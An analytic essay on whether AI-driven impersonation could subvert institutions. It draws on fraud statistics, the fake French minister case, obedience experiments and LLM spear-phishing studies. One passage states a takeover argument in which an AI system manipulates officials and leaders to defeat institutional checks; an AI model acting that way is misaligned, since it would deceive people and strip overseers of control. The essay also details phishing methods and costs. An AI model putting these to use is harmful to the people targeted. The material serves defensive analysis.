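# Whether AI-enabled mass impersonation could subvert human institutions

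## What impersonation must achieve to subvert an institution

Impersonation is presenting oneself as a particular real person, or as an invented one, so that others will believe or obey. This kind of fraud used to take a lot of work, because somebody had to learn the voice, write the letters and stay on the telephone. AI systems can now write in anyone's style, imitate voices and faces, and hold thousands of conversations at once. This makes each attempt cheap enough for mass impersonation, which means impersonating many people or approaching many targets.

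Impersonation fools people. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the Internet Crime Complaint Center of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of about $3.05 billion. In this fraud, someone poses as a colleague or supplier, often from that person's real, hijacked account, to divert a payment. The report also lists 32,424 complaints about people posing as government officials, with losses of about $798 million.

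Fooling an institution is harder to define than fooling a person. An institution is an organisation, such as an agency, company, court or software project, that acts through roles, rules and records. An impersonator who deceives one member can achieve only what that member's role allows, and any further effect depends on what the other members check.

### Terms

Social engineering means getting access, money or information by deceiving people instead of by breaking technical defences. One example is tricking a help desk into resetting someone else's password. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions of *social engineering* in its glossary. Some cover only tricking people out of information such as passwords, while the broader ones, which are more useful here, also include unauthorised access and fraud.

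Phishing is social engineering by message, in which a false sender tries to make the recipient click, pay or reveal something. For example, an email from "the IT department" might link to a copy of the company's login page. One definition in NIST's *phishing* entry describes an attack in which the target deals with a counterfeit of the service that normally checks their identity, and gives away information that the attacker then uses to pose as the target to the real service. So in a single attack, the attacker can impersonate the institution to the employee and then the employee to the institution. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors each message to its recipient, for example by naming the recipient's manager and mentioning Friday's deadline. Experimenters often report a click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link, which measures a first step rather than completed thefts.

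A voice clone is computer-generated speech that imitates a real person, such as a voicemail in a chief executive's voice asking for an urgent transfer. A deepfake does the same in images or video. Communications of the ACM describes a case in which an employee joined a live video meeting with faked executives and discovered the fraud only after checking with headquarters in London. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "deep fake" more broadly, to include audio as well as images and video, and fake objects, places and events as well as people.

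A persona is an invented identity that someone keeps up over time, with a history, accounts and relationships. For example, a persona might be a freelance programmer who exists only as a CV, a photograph and a year of helpful messages.

Persuasion is changing people's minds through any kind of communication, and manipulation is doing so by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment. A contractor could persuade a minister with accurate cost figures or manipulate the minister with invented ones, and would need no false identity for either. An AI system that openly presents itself as an AI could also manipulate an official who consults it, so evidence about impersonation covers only part of what manipulation might do.

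### Three degrees of subversion

Subverting an institution means making it act against its own purposes. In the mildest case, it is tricked once into handing over money, data or access, as when a finance office pays a forged invoice. Its aims and how it makes decisions stay the same, and it usually finds out eventually that something went wrong.

A wrong decision is worse, because the impersonator gets the institution to use its authority. The institution grants a benefit to someone who does not exist, hires a person under a false name, or adopts a rule because of support that nobody gave. Other people then rely on the decision until someone overturns it.

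An outsider has lasting control of an institution if they repeatedly steer its decisions and continue to do so after its members have had a fair chance to notice and correct the problem. A reasonable test is whether the control would survive the discovery of any one deception. If exposing one false email or employee would end it, the institution has suffered a loss or made a wrong decision, perhaps a very bad one, but the outsider does not have lasting control.

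The size of an attack's effect does not determine how far it has subverted an institution. A theft of $100 million is still only a loss if the company's board and accounts work as before, while a small change to who may approve payments could be a step towards control. Duration can also mislead. A thief who reads an agency's mail for a year has lasting access, but not lasting control unless the thief also uses that access to direct what the agency does.

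### How an institution decides that a request is real

Suppose a city's finance office receives an email that appears to come from a building contractor and asks for the next payment to go to a new bank account. The office has roughly six ways to check whether the request is real or limit the damage if it isn't, and AI imitation affects some of them much more than others.

The clerk may recognise the sender by the contractor's writing style, voice on the telephone or face on a video call. AI weakens this check the most. Fortune (2025) reported that by the end of 2025 deepfakes were realistic enough to fool nonexpert viewers reliably in many everyday settings, including low-resolution video calls. Text gives no better protection. The FBI warns that chat generators quickly produce official-sounding emails in the style of a company's chief executive, and that investment fraudsters use AI to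 generate thousands of different conversations. A warning that reproduces one known scam message helps less when every target receives a different one.

Complaints that mentioned AI still account for only about $30 million, or 1%, of the $3.05 billion lost to business email compromise. That figure is best read as a minimum, since the victim of a good imitation may never learn that a machine produced it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud similarly do not realise how far AI was involved.

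Credentials hold up better. If the contractor has to log in to a supplier portal to change its bank details, an impersonator with a perfect copy of its director's voice still needs the password. The impersonator can trick the owner into revealing it, so newer credentials leave the owner with nothing useful to reveal. A passkey, for instance, is a cryptographic key that the user's device will use only on the genuine site, so a fake login page can't capture anything usable. Biometric Update, a trade publication, calls the push for such phishing-resistant logins perhaps the most visible change in NIST's revised identity guidelines.

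The weak point is issuing or replacing a credential, because this often depends on recognizing a face next to a passport on a video call or a worried voice on a call to the help desk. In the same revision, NIST added controls against forged media and injection attacks, in which an attacker replaces the camera's feed to the checking software with false video.

The clerk can also make a separate-channel check, which means confirming the request by a route the requester did not supply, such as calling the contractor on the number already on file. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises victims never to change payment details without verifying the change with the intended recipient. This check still works against AI imitation, because an impersonator with a cloned voice can't answer the clerk's call unless they have also taken over the contractor's line. But the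 channel has to be truly separate. Fraudsters in business email compromise often control a real mailbox, so an emailed reply asking "is this really you?" goes straight to them. People also skip the call when they are busy or when the request sounds urgent and secret, and a fluent impersonator is good at making a request sound urgent.

Large payments usually need a second approver. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets out how agencies should arrange this in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). The standards bind only federal agencies, but GAO keeps them in line with a private-sector framework, and similar controls are familiar in most large organisations. Different people should authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the assets, so that no one person controls the whole of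 it. Managers may require several levels of approval where the risk is greater. GAO warns that two or more employees can get round these controls by colluding. An impersonator can have the same effect by deceiving honest employees. If the impersonator convinces a clerk, and the clerk's supervisor approves the request because the clerk vouched for it, only the clerk has judged whether it is genuine.

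An impersonator's request must also fit the institution's own records, such as a contract, the sequence of earlier invoices, and the amount due for the work done. AI makes plausible paperwork easy to produce, which weakens any check that relies on documents the requester sent in. It does not by itself change the institution's records. To make a request that fits them, an impersonator needs either access to the records or enough knowledge of what they contain.

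Finally, the institution can find the error afterwards and undo it. GAO calls controls of this type detective, as opposed to preventive, and notes that their value depends on how quickly someone acts on what they find. In 2025 the FBI started its procedure for freezing stolen bank transfers in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. The rate was 61% for transfers to domestic accounts and, by subtraction, about 52% for transfers abroad. These cases were reported early enough to be worth pursuing, so the rate for all fraud must be far lower (total reported losses that year were $20.9 billion), and frozen money still has to be returned to the victim.

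In one case, an older person in Missouri who was about to complete a property purchase received an email in March 2025, apparently from the title company handling the sale, with instructions to wire over $1.3 million. After a complaint, the FBI worked with banks to freeze the receiving account. In April a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions, which proved to be fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the wire. The banks caught the second fraud through the account's record from another victim's complaint, without anyone having to recognise a fake voice or writing style.

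Institutions can't always reverse what an impersonator has caused, and the limits have little to do with AI. A bank can recall a wire transfer only for a while, and an agency can't make a secret confidential again once someone has read it.

### The arithmetic of scale

When imitation costs little, impersonators make more attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds even if each is no more convincing than before. If each of n targets complies independently with probability p, the chance that all of them refuse is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one complies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. More attempts also make detection more likely. If each target independently reports the attempt with probability r, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

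With n = 30, p = 0.10 and r = 0.05, the chance that somebody complies is about 96%, and the chance that somebody reports is about 79%. Contacting more targets raises both chances. The input values are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Click rates among real staff, such as those from a trial on 7,700 university employees, measure something narrower than compliance. The table below uses the same p and r, and its last column assumes that no target both complies and reports.

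| Targets | Someone complies | Someone reports | Someone complies and nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | 21% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% | 0.6% |

An attacker who needs to stay unnoticed does best with about ten targets here. An attacker who only wants to be paid once may not care about being reported, provided the money moves before anyone acts on the report. It also helps the attacker to spread the attempts out. Targeting one person in each of thirty cities gives the same 96% chance that somebody pays, but each city has only a 5% chance of a report from its own staff. The other twenty-nine cities don't learn of a report unless some shared body passes the warning on, as happened between Missouri and Oregon.

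Lasting control differs because the impersonator has to keep dealing with the same institution. If ten officials each hear from a false colleague once every working day for a year, that makes about 2,500 contacts. Even if each contact has only a 0.1% chance of being reported, the chance of getting through the year without a report is about 8%. The real chance could be higher, since people stop questioning someone they have come to trust, or lower, since colleagues compare notes. A report also achieves nothing if the person who receives it has been deceived too.

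That last possibility is the most important weakness in the calculations so far, which all assume independence. Suppose that an action needs five approvers, and that each wrongly approves a false request one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on the same false source, such as a forged briefing or a deceived colleague whom everybody trusts, the chance can be as high as 0.1. This is called correlated failure, because the shared source makes the safeguards fail together. An impersonator who tried 1,000 such institutions would have about a 1% chance of getting through at any of them if the approvers' errors were independent, but would expect to get through at 100 if the errors were fully correlated.

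Most real arrangements presumably lie in between, but even a small departure from independence can greatly increase the risk. If the five approvers share a source one time in ten and are otherwise independent, the chance that all of them fail is about 1%, a thousand times the chance if they were always independent. So the number of signatures on a form is a poor guide to its safety. It matters more whether at least one approver looks at something the requester could not have supplied.

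### Two opposed positions

In one version of the takeover argument, an AI system could defeat human institutions through manipulation alone. The reasoning is that every check ultimately depends on people, and a sufficiently capable system could manipulate both the people who do the checking and the people they check. It could also choose its targets, including leaders, and wait for a crisis.

Sceptics argue that changing what people do is much harder than reaching them, and that institutions and the public adapt to new tricks. *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, predicts that people will discount what AI systems tell them, much as they already discount politicians and news media they distrust. On this view, better imitation would lead to more fraud and some bad decisions but would not give anyone control of an institution.

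## The fake French defence minister and other impersonations before AI

In 2015 and 2016 a group of fraudsters posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked heads of state, executives and wealthy individuals for money to pay secret ransoms. They worked by telephone, and sometimes on video with a silicone mask, without voice clones or deepfakes, so every approach took time and effort. Their trial established roughly how many targets they approached and who paid. The case therefore gives a baseline for assessing the sceptics' claim that changing what people do is much harder than reaching them.

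### The calls

According to the BBC's *The fake French minister in a silicone mask who stole millions* (2019), the first caller usually claimed to belong to the minister's inner circle, for instance as his special adviser Jean-Claude Mallet, and arranged a conversation with the "minister". At first these conversations took place by phone. Later the group held some of them on Skype, where the impostor wore a custom-made mask of Le Drian and sat in a copy of his office, with flags and a portrait of President François Hollande. The mask would not have survived a close look, so the group kept the impostor badly lit and some distance from the camera, and made sure the connection was poor and the call short.

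The fake minister usually said that France was negotiating an urgent release of hostages in Syria and could not publicly use taxpayers' money to pay terrorists. France officially pays no ransoms, which helped explain why a minister would turn to a private friend of the country, ask for silence and name a foreign bank account. The New York Times' *Paris Court Convicts 6 in $50 Million Fake-Identity Scheme* (2020) describes the supporting paperwork: emails from supposed aides, official-looking letterheads, and forged French central bank documents that seemed to show the state repaying the money. Le Drian was a convenient choice because a defence minister might plausibly handle a hostage case, and he was obscure enough abroad that few targets would have known his face and manner well.

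In 2015 a French court sentenced Gilbert Chikli, whom the courts later found to be one of the two masterminds, to seven years in prison for impersonating chief executives and persuading their employees to send money for bogus top-secret operations. Investigators believe he first used Le Drian's identity shortly afterwards, to demand millions of euros from the Tunisian government under a forged contract for Tiger helicopters. Tunisia had never ordered any helicopters, and someone spotted the forgery at the last moment. The group then switched from invoices, which a government can check against its records, to ransoms, for which nobody would expect a record.

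### Who paid and who refused

The group approached more than 150 targets, including embassies, foreign governments, charities, the archbishops of Paris and Lyon, and the chief executives of large companies. *Fraudsters Impersonating French Minister Jailed for Scamming Moroccan King, Other VIPs* lists the king of Morocco, the president of Gabon and the companies Ubisoft and PSA among those contacted, though its headline wrongly implies that the king paid.

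Court testimony identified three people who sent money. The Aga Khan, spiritual leader of the Ismaili Muslims, wired more than $20 million in March 2016. Corinne Mentzelopoulos, who owned the Château Margaux wine estate, sent over $6 million that month. The Turkish businessman Inan Kirac sent $47 million in November and December of that year.

Those sums add up to at least $73 million, whereas Free Malaysia Today's *Fraudsters who posed as French minister to steal €55 mil* (2020) puts the victims' total at €55 million, or about $65 million. The likeliest reason for the gap is that some of the money never reached the fraudsters. The Aga Khan made five transfers to Poland and China, and after the freezing of three of them €7.7 million was missing, as Courthouse News reported from the appeal. The BBC's *Le Drian case* gives Château Margaux's loss as €3 million, well below what its owner sent.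 The court awarded Kirac €44 million in damages. These three figures come to €54.7 million, so €55 million is probably the net loss. (An estimate of €80 million circulated before the trial.)

Three of more than 150 targets paid, a success rate of just under 2%, yet the fraud brought in an average of about €370,000 per target approached. Most of the money came from one man, Kirac. If he had refused, the total would have been around €11 million. Approaching many people also made it more likely that someone would pay. At a 2% success rate, a fraudster who tries 30 independent targets has a 45% chance of at least one payment, and one who tries 150 has a 95% chance.

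All three payers could presumably commit very large sums on their own authority. In a foreign government or a large company, several people would normally handle a payment of that size, and none of the payers named in the testimony was a government or large company. The three cases fit the idea that institutions resist impersonation better than rich individuals do, but they are too few to prove it.

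The known refusals had different causes. Macky Sall, then president of Senegal, knew Le Drian well, and the two used the familiar French *tu* with each other. When the impostor used the formal *vous*, Sall realised he was a fake. Guy-Petrus Lignac, of the family behind Petrus wines, came much closer to paying. He thought the man on the screen looked like Le Drian but balked at the amount, and later told a documentary that "maybe if he had asked for less money, I might have said yes". So a refusal does not always mean the target detected the fraud. Smaller requests might well have raised the success rate, though not necessarily the total stolen. The 2% success rate also doesn't measure how convincing the mask was, since a target who hung up on the "adviser" never saw it.

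Many others contacted the Defence Ministry, the simplest kind of separate-channel check. Their reports led the ministry to alert investigators in July 2015, eight months before the Aga Khan and Mentzelopoulos paid and sixteen months before Kirac did. The people who checked protected themselves, and some of the more sceptical targets made recordings of their calls that later helped convict the callers. But the ministry's alert evidently did not stop the later payments, and each new target still had to discover the fraud separately.

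The fraud ended after Chikli travelled in August 2017 to Ukraine, where police arrested him at France's request. His phone held searches for terms like "silicon mask", and investigators said that voice analysis had matched the impostor's voice to his. He denied any involvement and blamed copycats. In March 2020 a Paris court convicted six men and acquitted another. It sentenced Chikli to eleven years and his associate Anthony Lasarevitsch to seven. That September an appeal court upheld Lasarevitsch's sentence and reduced Chikli's to ten.

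Early in 2019, while Chikli was in jail, embassies began hearing of a new fake Le Drian who was asking "friends of France" for money. Israeli police arrested three people near Tel Aviv that February, and the calls stopped, at least for a time. Evidently, other people could use the method without Chikli, whom the courts held responsible for it. Even so, it is only known to have succeeded in taking money, which is the mildest degree of subversion. No government is known to have changed a decision because of the false minister, let alone come under lasting control.

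### Two experiments with a doctor's voice

Criminal cases record only the calls that somebody reported, whereas experimenters who place the calls themselves can count every refusal. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published a study of whether nurses would obey a dangerous order from a doctor they had never met. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the design and later attempts to repeat the study.

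A researcher calling himself "Dr Smith" phoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He asked each to find a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and to give a patient 20 milligrams. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes. The nurses had at least four reasons to refuse: they did not know the caller, hospital rules forbade medication orders by telephone, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the labelled maximum. Astroten was a sugar pill that the researchers had invented, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient received it.

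Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the drug. Only one asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. In interviews soon afterwards, about half of those who obeyed said they had not noticed the excessive dose. The rest had noticed it but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. A clearer label would help only the nurses who missed the dose, so an institution would need another remedy for those who deferred to the doctor.

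In 1977 Rank and Jacobson reported a version closer to ordinary hospital practice. A caller telephoned 18 nurses, gave the name of a real doctor they knew, and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug they also knew. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the overdose.

Both samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They run from about 77% to almost 100% for Hofling's nurses and from about 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's. Rank and Jacobson made three changes at once, so it is harder to tell which mattered. The doctor's name should, if anything, have made the order more credible, although a nurse who knew him might also have noticed a wrong voice or an unusual request. The more likely explanations are the familiar drug, which let nurses judge the order on its content, and the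 colleagues, who could give a second opinion.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s help to separate these, because he varied who else was present while keeping the task much the same. He told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the best-known version, 65% continued to the highest setting. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, only 10% reached it. The actors gave no technical information about the shocks, so participants apparently needed only to see that refusing was possible.

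Having colleagues in the room does not guarantee this effect. In 2020 Delaloye and colleagues tested 48 hospital teams in a simulated emergency with a child patient, in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect drug order. Half the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to obey when their members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. In a 2022 simulation by Violato and colleagues, 21 of 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students did not directly challenge a senior doctor who kept failing at a procedure.

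| Experiment | Source of the order | Other people's judgment | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling, 1966 | Unknown "doctor" on the telephone | Little available at night | 21 of 22 nurses |
| Rank and Jacobson, 1977 | Caller using a known doctor's name | Nurses free to consult | 2 of 18 nurses |
| Delaloye, 2020 | Senior doctor in the room | Whole team present | 24 of 48 teams |
| Milgram, best-known version | Experimenter in the room | None | 65% of participants |
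| Milgram, with two refusers | Experimenter in the room | Two people refuse openly | 10% of participants |

These experiments differ in task, period and unit of measurement, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. Still, nurses almost always obeyed in one setting and rarely did in another, which makes it hard to treat obedience as a fixed trait of people or professions.

The hospital in Hofling's study had a written rule against telephone orders, which should have stopped every caller. The nurses explained that doctors often gave such orders anyway and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. A caller who sounded like a doctor could therefore use an exception that the staff already made for real doctors. Similarly, if a company's finance staff routinely waive the second signature when the chief executive is travelling, an impersonator would only need to sound like the chief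 executive and claim to be travelling.

People's predictions of their own behaviour are a poor guide to how well such rules work. Hofling's team described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. Most of the 33 were students, none had taken the calls, and none had an impatient doctor on the line, so the size of the gap between prediction and behaviour is uncertain. But a manager who is reassured when staff say they wouldn't fall for a false order is relying on much the same kind of evidence.

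### The false police officer

From 1994 a man phoned restaurants and grocery shops, claimed to be a police officer, and told managers he needed their help with an investigation. On his instructions, managers strip-searched employees and in some cases forced them into other humiliating acts. In at least two cases the victim was a customer. Over about ten years, people in 30 US states reported more than 70 such calls, mostly to fast-food restaurants in small towns.

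Many of these restaurants belonged to national chains, whose head offices and lawyers would have stopped the search at once. But the manager handled the call alone in a back office. The caller did not have to deceive the company, because a branch manager had enough authority over an employee to do the harm.

The best-known call, to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in 2004, was exposed as a hoax after a maintenance worker refused to take part. The assistant manager then telephoned her own manager, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and learned that the claim was false. Police arrested a man, and a jury acquitted him of all charges. Police said the calls ended after the arrest, but no court has established who made them.

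### The missing refusals

The record of the strip-search hoaxes is too incomplete to estimate how often managers obeyed the caller, so it does not establish that people will do almost anything for a voice that claims authority. A manager who laughed and hung up had little reason to tell anyone, while one who carried out a search left a victim, and often a police report and a lawsuit. Nobody knows whether the man made closer to 100 calls, in which case most of his targets may have obeyed, or closer to 5,000, in which case nearly all of them refused.

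The 2% success rate in the Le Drian case could be too high or too low. Some targets probably hung up and told nobody, which would make the true rate lower. Others may have paid and kept quiet out of embarrassment, or because they still thought they were guarding a state secret, which would make it higher. If there were really 300 targets and only the three known payers paid, the rate was 1%. If there were only 150 targets but three more people paid in silence, it was 4%. The great majority refused in either case, so the finding that refusal was common is fairly safe, and it fits the theory that people are generally hard to fool. The exact rate is much less certain, and it should not be applied to other frauds, which ask different people for different things.

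The hospital experiments avoid this problem because the researchers knew how many calls they had made. But the researchers also chose the conditions, so the compliance rates of 95% and 11% apply only to those conditions.

### Secrecy and urgency

Each of these callers supplied a reason to act before talking to anyone else. The false minister claimed to be handling a state secret with lives at stake. Dr Smith claimed to be ten minutes away and in a hurry. The false policeman kept managers on the line and said the investigation needed their help now. Such pressure may cloud a person's thinking, but for institutions it probably matters more that only one person judges the request.

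Demanding secrecy can help an impersonator a lot by keeping the employee from consulting colleagues. A story that would convince one employee in five succeeds only one time in 25 if the employee must also convince a colleague who judges it independently. If the employee obeys a demand for secrecy, the chance goes back up to one in five, even though the story is no more believable.

People sometimes skip consulting colleagues in ordinary work, even when no impersonator is pressing them to. *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*, an interview study, found that nurses typically verified doctors' orders, often in pairs, but sometimes skipped this check and relied on routine when wards were busy. A caller who invents an emergency deliberately creates the same conditions. Mental strain alone may be a weaker explanation for skipped checks. In the simulation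 by Violato and colleagues, students under a higher cognitive load unexpectedly challenged the senior doctor more often, although one study of 59 students can't settle the question.

None of these experiments varied secrecy or urgency alone, so their effect on whether targets consult someone else can only be inferred from the pattern of cases. The inference is fairly strong, because some targets did consult someone and the deception failed. Targets who telephoned the Defence Ministry learned that the minister was fake, and the Kentucky hoax collapsed once a second person objected and the assistant manager called her own boss. Fraudsters who clone executives with AI depend on targets not checking as much as the man in the silicone mask did.

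An institution can require a second person to approve any request that comes with a demand for secrecy or haste. This can hinder legitimate requests, since governments sometimes negotiate for hostages in secret and doctors sometimes need a drug at once. To reduce the problem, a ministry can name in advance a few people who may hear about any confidential payment, and a hospital can keep a pharmacist on call at night. The check then delays a genuine emergency request by a few minutes, and a caller can no longer choose who hears the request.

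## A phishing experiment on 7,700 university employees

Like Hofling's team, researchers who study phishing can count every refusal, because they send the harmless fake emails themselves. AI can now write a different email for each recipient. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent one simulated phishing email to each of 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular security training. The recipients included researchers, administrators, technicians and working students.

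### The attacker and the four emails

The researchers imagined an outsider with modest means who has a list of staff email addresses and knows only what a web search turns up about each person. The attacker runs freely available AI models on private hardware, so that no AI company can monitor the work, and sends emails under invented names from plausible outside domains. Employees who clicked the link saw a page explaining that the email was an exercise, and the researchers counted the click as a success for the attacker.

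For AI spear phishing, a chain of models ran a search on each email address, summarised the results as a profile, picked a suitable sender and wrote a message, typically a conference invitation, a seminar announcement or a proposal to collaborate. For human spear phishing, a senior security researcher did the same job from similar material, spending five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing. The two generic emails had the same text for every recipient. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one, an invitation to a survey about the university's internal communication, and the team adapted the other, a fake password reset, from an earlier training exercise.

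Spear phishing requires information about the target, so the researchers could not assign everyone at random. They found public information about 4,010 employees and none about the other 3,731, who all received generic emails. From the 4,010, they picked 100 at random for human spear phishing and 600 for generic emails, and sent AI spear phishing emails to the remaining 3,310.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
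|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Human spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| AI generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Human generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The authors give 10.0% for AI spear phishing because they divide that figure by emails sent.)

The two generic emails did about equally well, so AI authorship alone made no clear difference. Personal detail did raise the click rate, but the paper's conclusion that it almost tripled the rate overstates what the AI achieved. The paper's factor of 2.74 includes human-written spear phishing, and it compares people who have public profiles with a generic group in which most people have none. The 600 randomly chosen employees allow a fairer comparison. Of the 547 who received generic emails, 32 (5.9%) clicked, against 10.4% for AI spear phishing. On this measure, AI personalisation raised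 the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 2.5).

Even a factor of 1.8 is large given how little the emails cost. Generating them for all 4,010 people with public information took about 50 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $120, or about $0.03 per email and $0.30 per click. The human expert was more than twice as successful but needed about half an hour of work per click. Writing to all 3,310 people would have taken the expert nearly ten weeks of full-time work and, at the same click rate, produced about 800 clicks. A well-funded attacker could have paid for that before AI existed, so the models mainly make the method available to attackers who could not have afforded it.

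The AI emails were conference invitations, so they also lacked urgency, a common warning sign of phishing. In a follow-up survey, recipients of AI spear phishing reported feeling little pressure to click, though only 11 of them responded.

### People with long public profiles

The people with the most public information clicked least, though one might expect them to be the easiest to deceive. The researchers divided the recipients of AI spear phishing into three similar-sized groups by profile length. The click rate was 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones.

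People with long profiles do not seem to have been more careful in general. When sent generic emails, 5.5% clicked, the same share as people with short profiles. Personalisation roughly doubled the click rate for people with short and medium profiles and barely changed it for those with long ones, though each of these groups had only about 180 people.

Czybik and colleagues trace the problem to the models. Given more material, the models paraphrased more, kept slightly fewer specific details and drifted from the person's actual work. A stronger model might not do this, so a long public profile is not reliable protection.

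### What the click rates leave out

Some features of the experiment probably kept the click rates down. The university told staff a week beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming, and it had run similar exercises before. The models were also small (3 to 14 billion parameters) and far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The paper treats the human expert's 24.2% as an upper bound for better models, but it is possible to write more effective emails than an expert can in seven minutes each. The 24.2% also comes from only 99 delivered emails, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

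The researchers put their sending server on the university's whitelist, so the spam filter could not block anything. This probably inflated the results very little, because the university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails they tested it on. A real security team could have stopped more of the emails once it knew about the campaign, by blocking the names of the limited set of invented senders.

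All the results come from one university, where employees routinely get invitations from strangers as part of their job. The rates might be quite different at a bank or a ministry.

The largest gap in the evidence is between a click and a loss. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) gives some idea of what happens after a click. The researchers worked with a large company that sent each of 14,733 employees eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. About 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling an attachment's hidden program. The true share is probably lower, because the company could not detect people who opened an attachment and went no further, and did not check whether the passwords were real.

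Nobody has a good estimate of how often a click ends in a theft. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) uses rates from online marketing in its economic model of phishing, with between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks leading to a sale. If those rates applied in Braunschweig, the 330 clicks would have led to between 2 and 26 thefts. One stolen password can be enough to enter an institution's systems, but what the attacker can do next depends on further checks, such as a second login factor and limits on what each account can access.

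### Why studies disagree about click rates

Heiding and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated emails, about five times the Braunschweig rate. The click rate was also 54% for emails written by human experts, 56% for AI emails corrected by humans, and 12% for ordinary spam. The paper appeared in 2026 but used models from 2024, mainly GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

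Much of the difference comes from who the participants were. They were 101 volunteers, recruited around universities with the offer of a $5 gift card. They had stated their affiliation and field and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they expected messages from strangers about their work, while the staff in Braunschweig expected phishing. The volunteers' answers also helped the software find the right person online, which it did in 96% of cases.

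The tie between AI and human experts is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The experts also used the same cross-disciplinary research project in every email, while the AI tailored each email closely to its recipient. A formatting accident altered the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of those recipients clicked. Among the other 13, the rate works out at about 38%. In Braunschweig, where the human and the models had the same kind of information, the human easily beat the models, although they were weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

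A phishing email's story can matter more than its author or its personal details. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital organisation in California, who received simulated phishing for eight months. A fake notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and a fake change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Neither email was tailored to its recipient. The vacation email fooled a larger share of recipients than even the human-written spear phishing in Braunschweig. The generic emails in Braunschweig, a password reset and a survey, may simply have been dull. An attacker with a good generic story might gain little from personalisation.

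| Study | Participants | What they expected | Click rate per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university employees | A phishing exercise soon | 3.7% to 24.2% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers | Marketing emails | 12% to 56% |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 hospital employees | Occasional exercises | 1.8% to 30.8% |
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 company employees | Occasional exercises | 5.7% on average |

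The share of employees who click at least once also rises the longer the researchers keep trying. At the hospital, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once after eight months. In the study by Lain and colleagues, 32% clicked on at least one of the eight emails. If a small group of gullible people had made nearly all the clicks, these totals would have levelled off early. Most people seem vulnerable to some message at some moment. Hundreds of hospital employees who had avoided seven emails clicked on the eighth.

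In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked people why a message convinced them, which field experiments can rarely do. They showed 180 working adults in the United States simulated phishing emails by GPT-4o, labelled as such. When an email mentioned only the person's workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of responses. This rose to 43.0% when the email also mentioned their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. These figures are stated intentions from a survey, so they do not belong in the table of click rates.

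The participants' reasons help explain the odd result for long profiles in Braunschweig. Accurate details about their work made an email convincing, while wrong ones exposed it as fake. For example, one email asked a participant who did not write lesson plans to bring some. People in this survey had supplied the details themselves, so more information usually meant more accurate information. The models in Braunschweig had to extract the details from web pages, and they used the information less faithfully when they had more of it.

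### Training and warnings

Institutions mostly respond to phishing by training their staff. The hospital study is one of the best tests of such training because it included a control group. Employees who clicked a phishing link saw one of four kinds of training page, or an error message if they were in the control group. Over the following months, the trained groups' click rate averaged only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The hospital also required annual general security training, and employees who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had completed it many months earlier.

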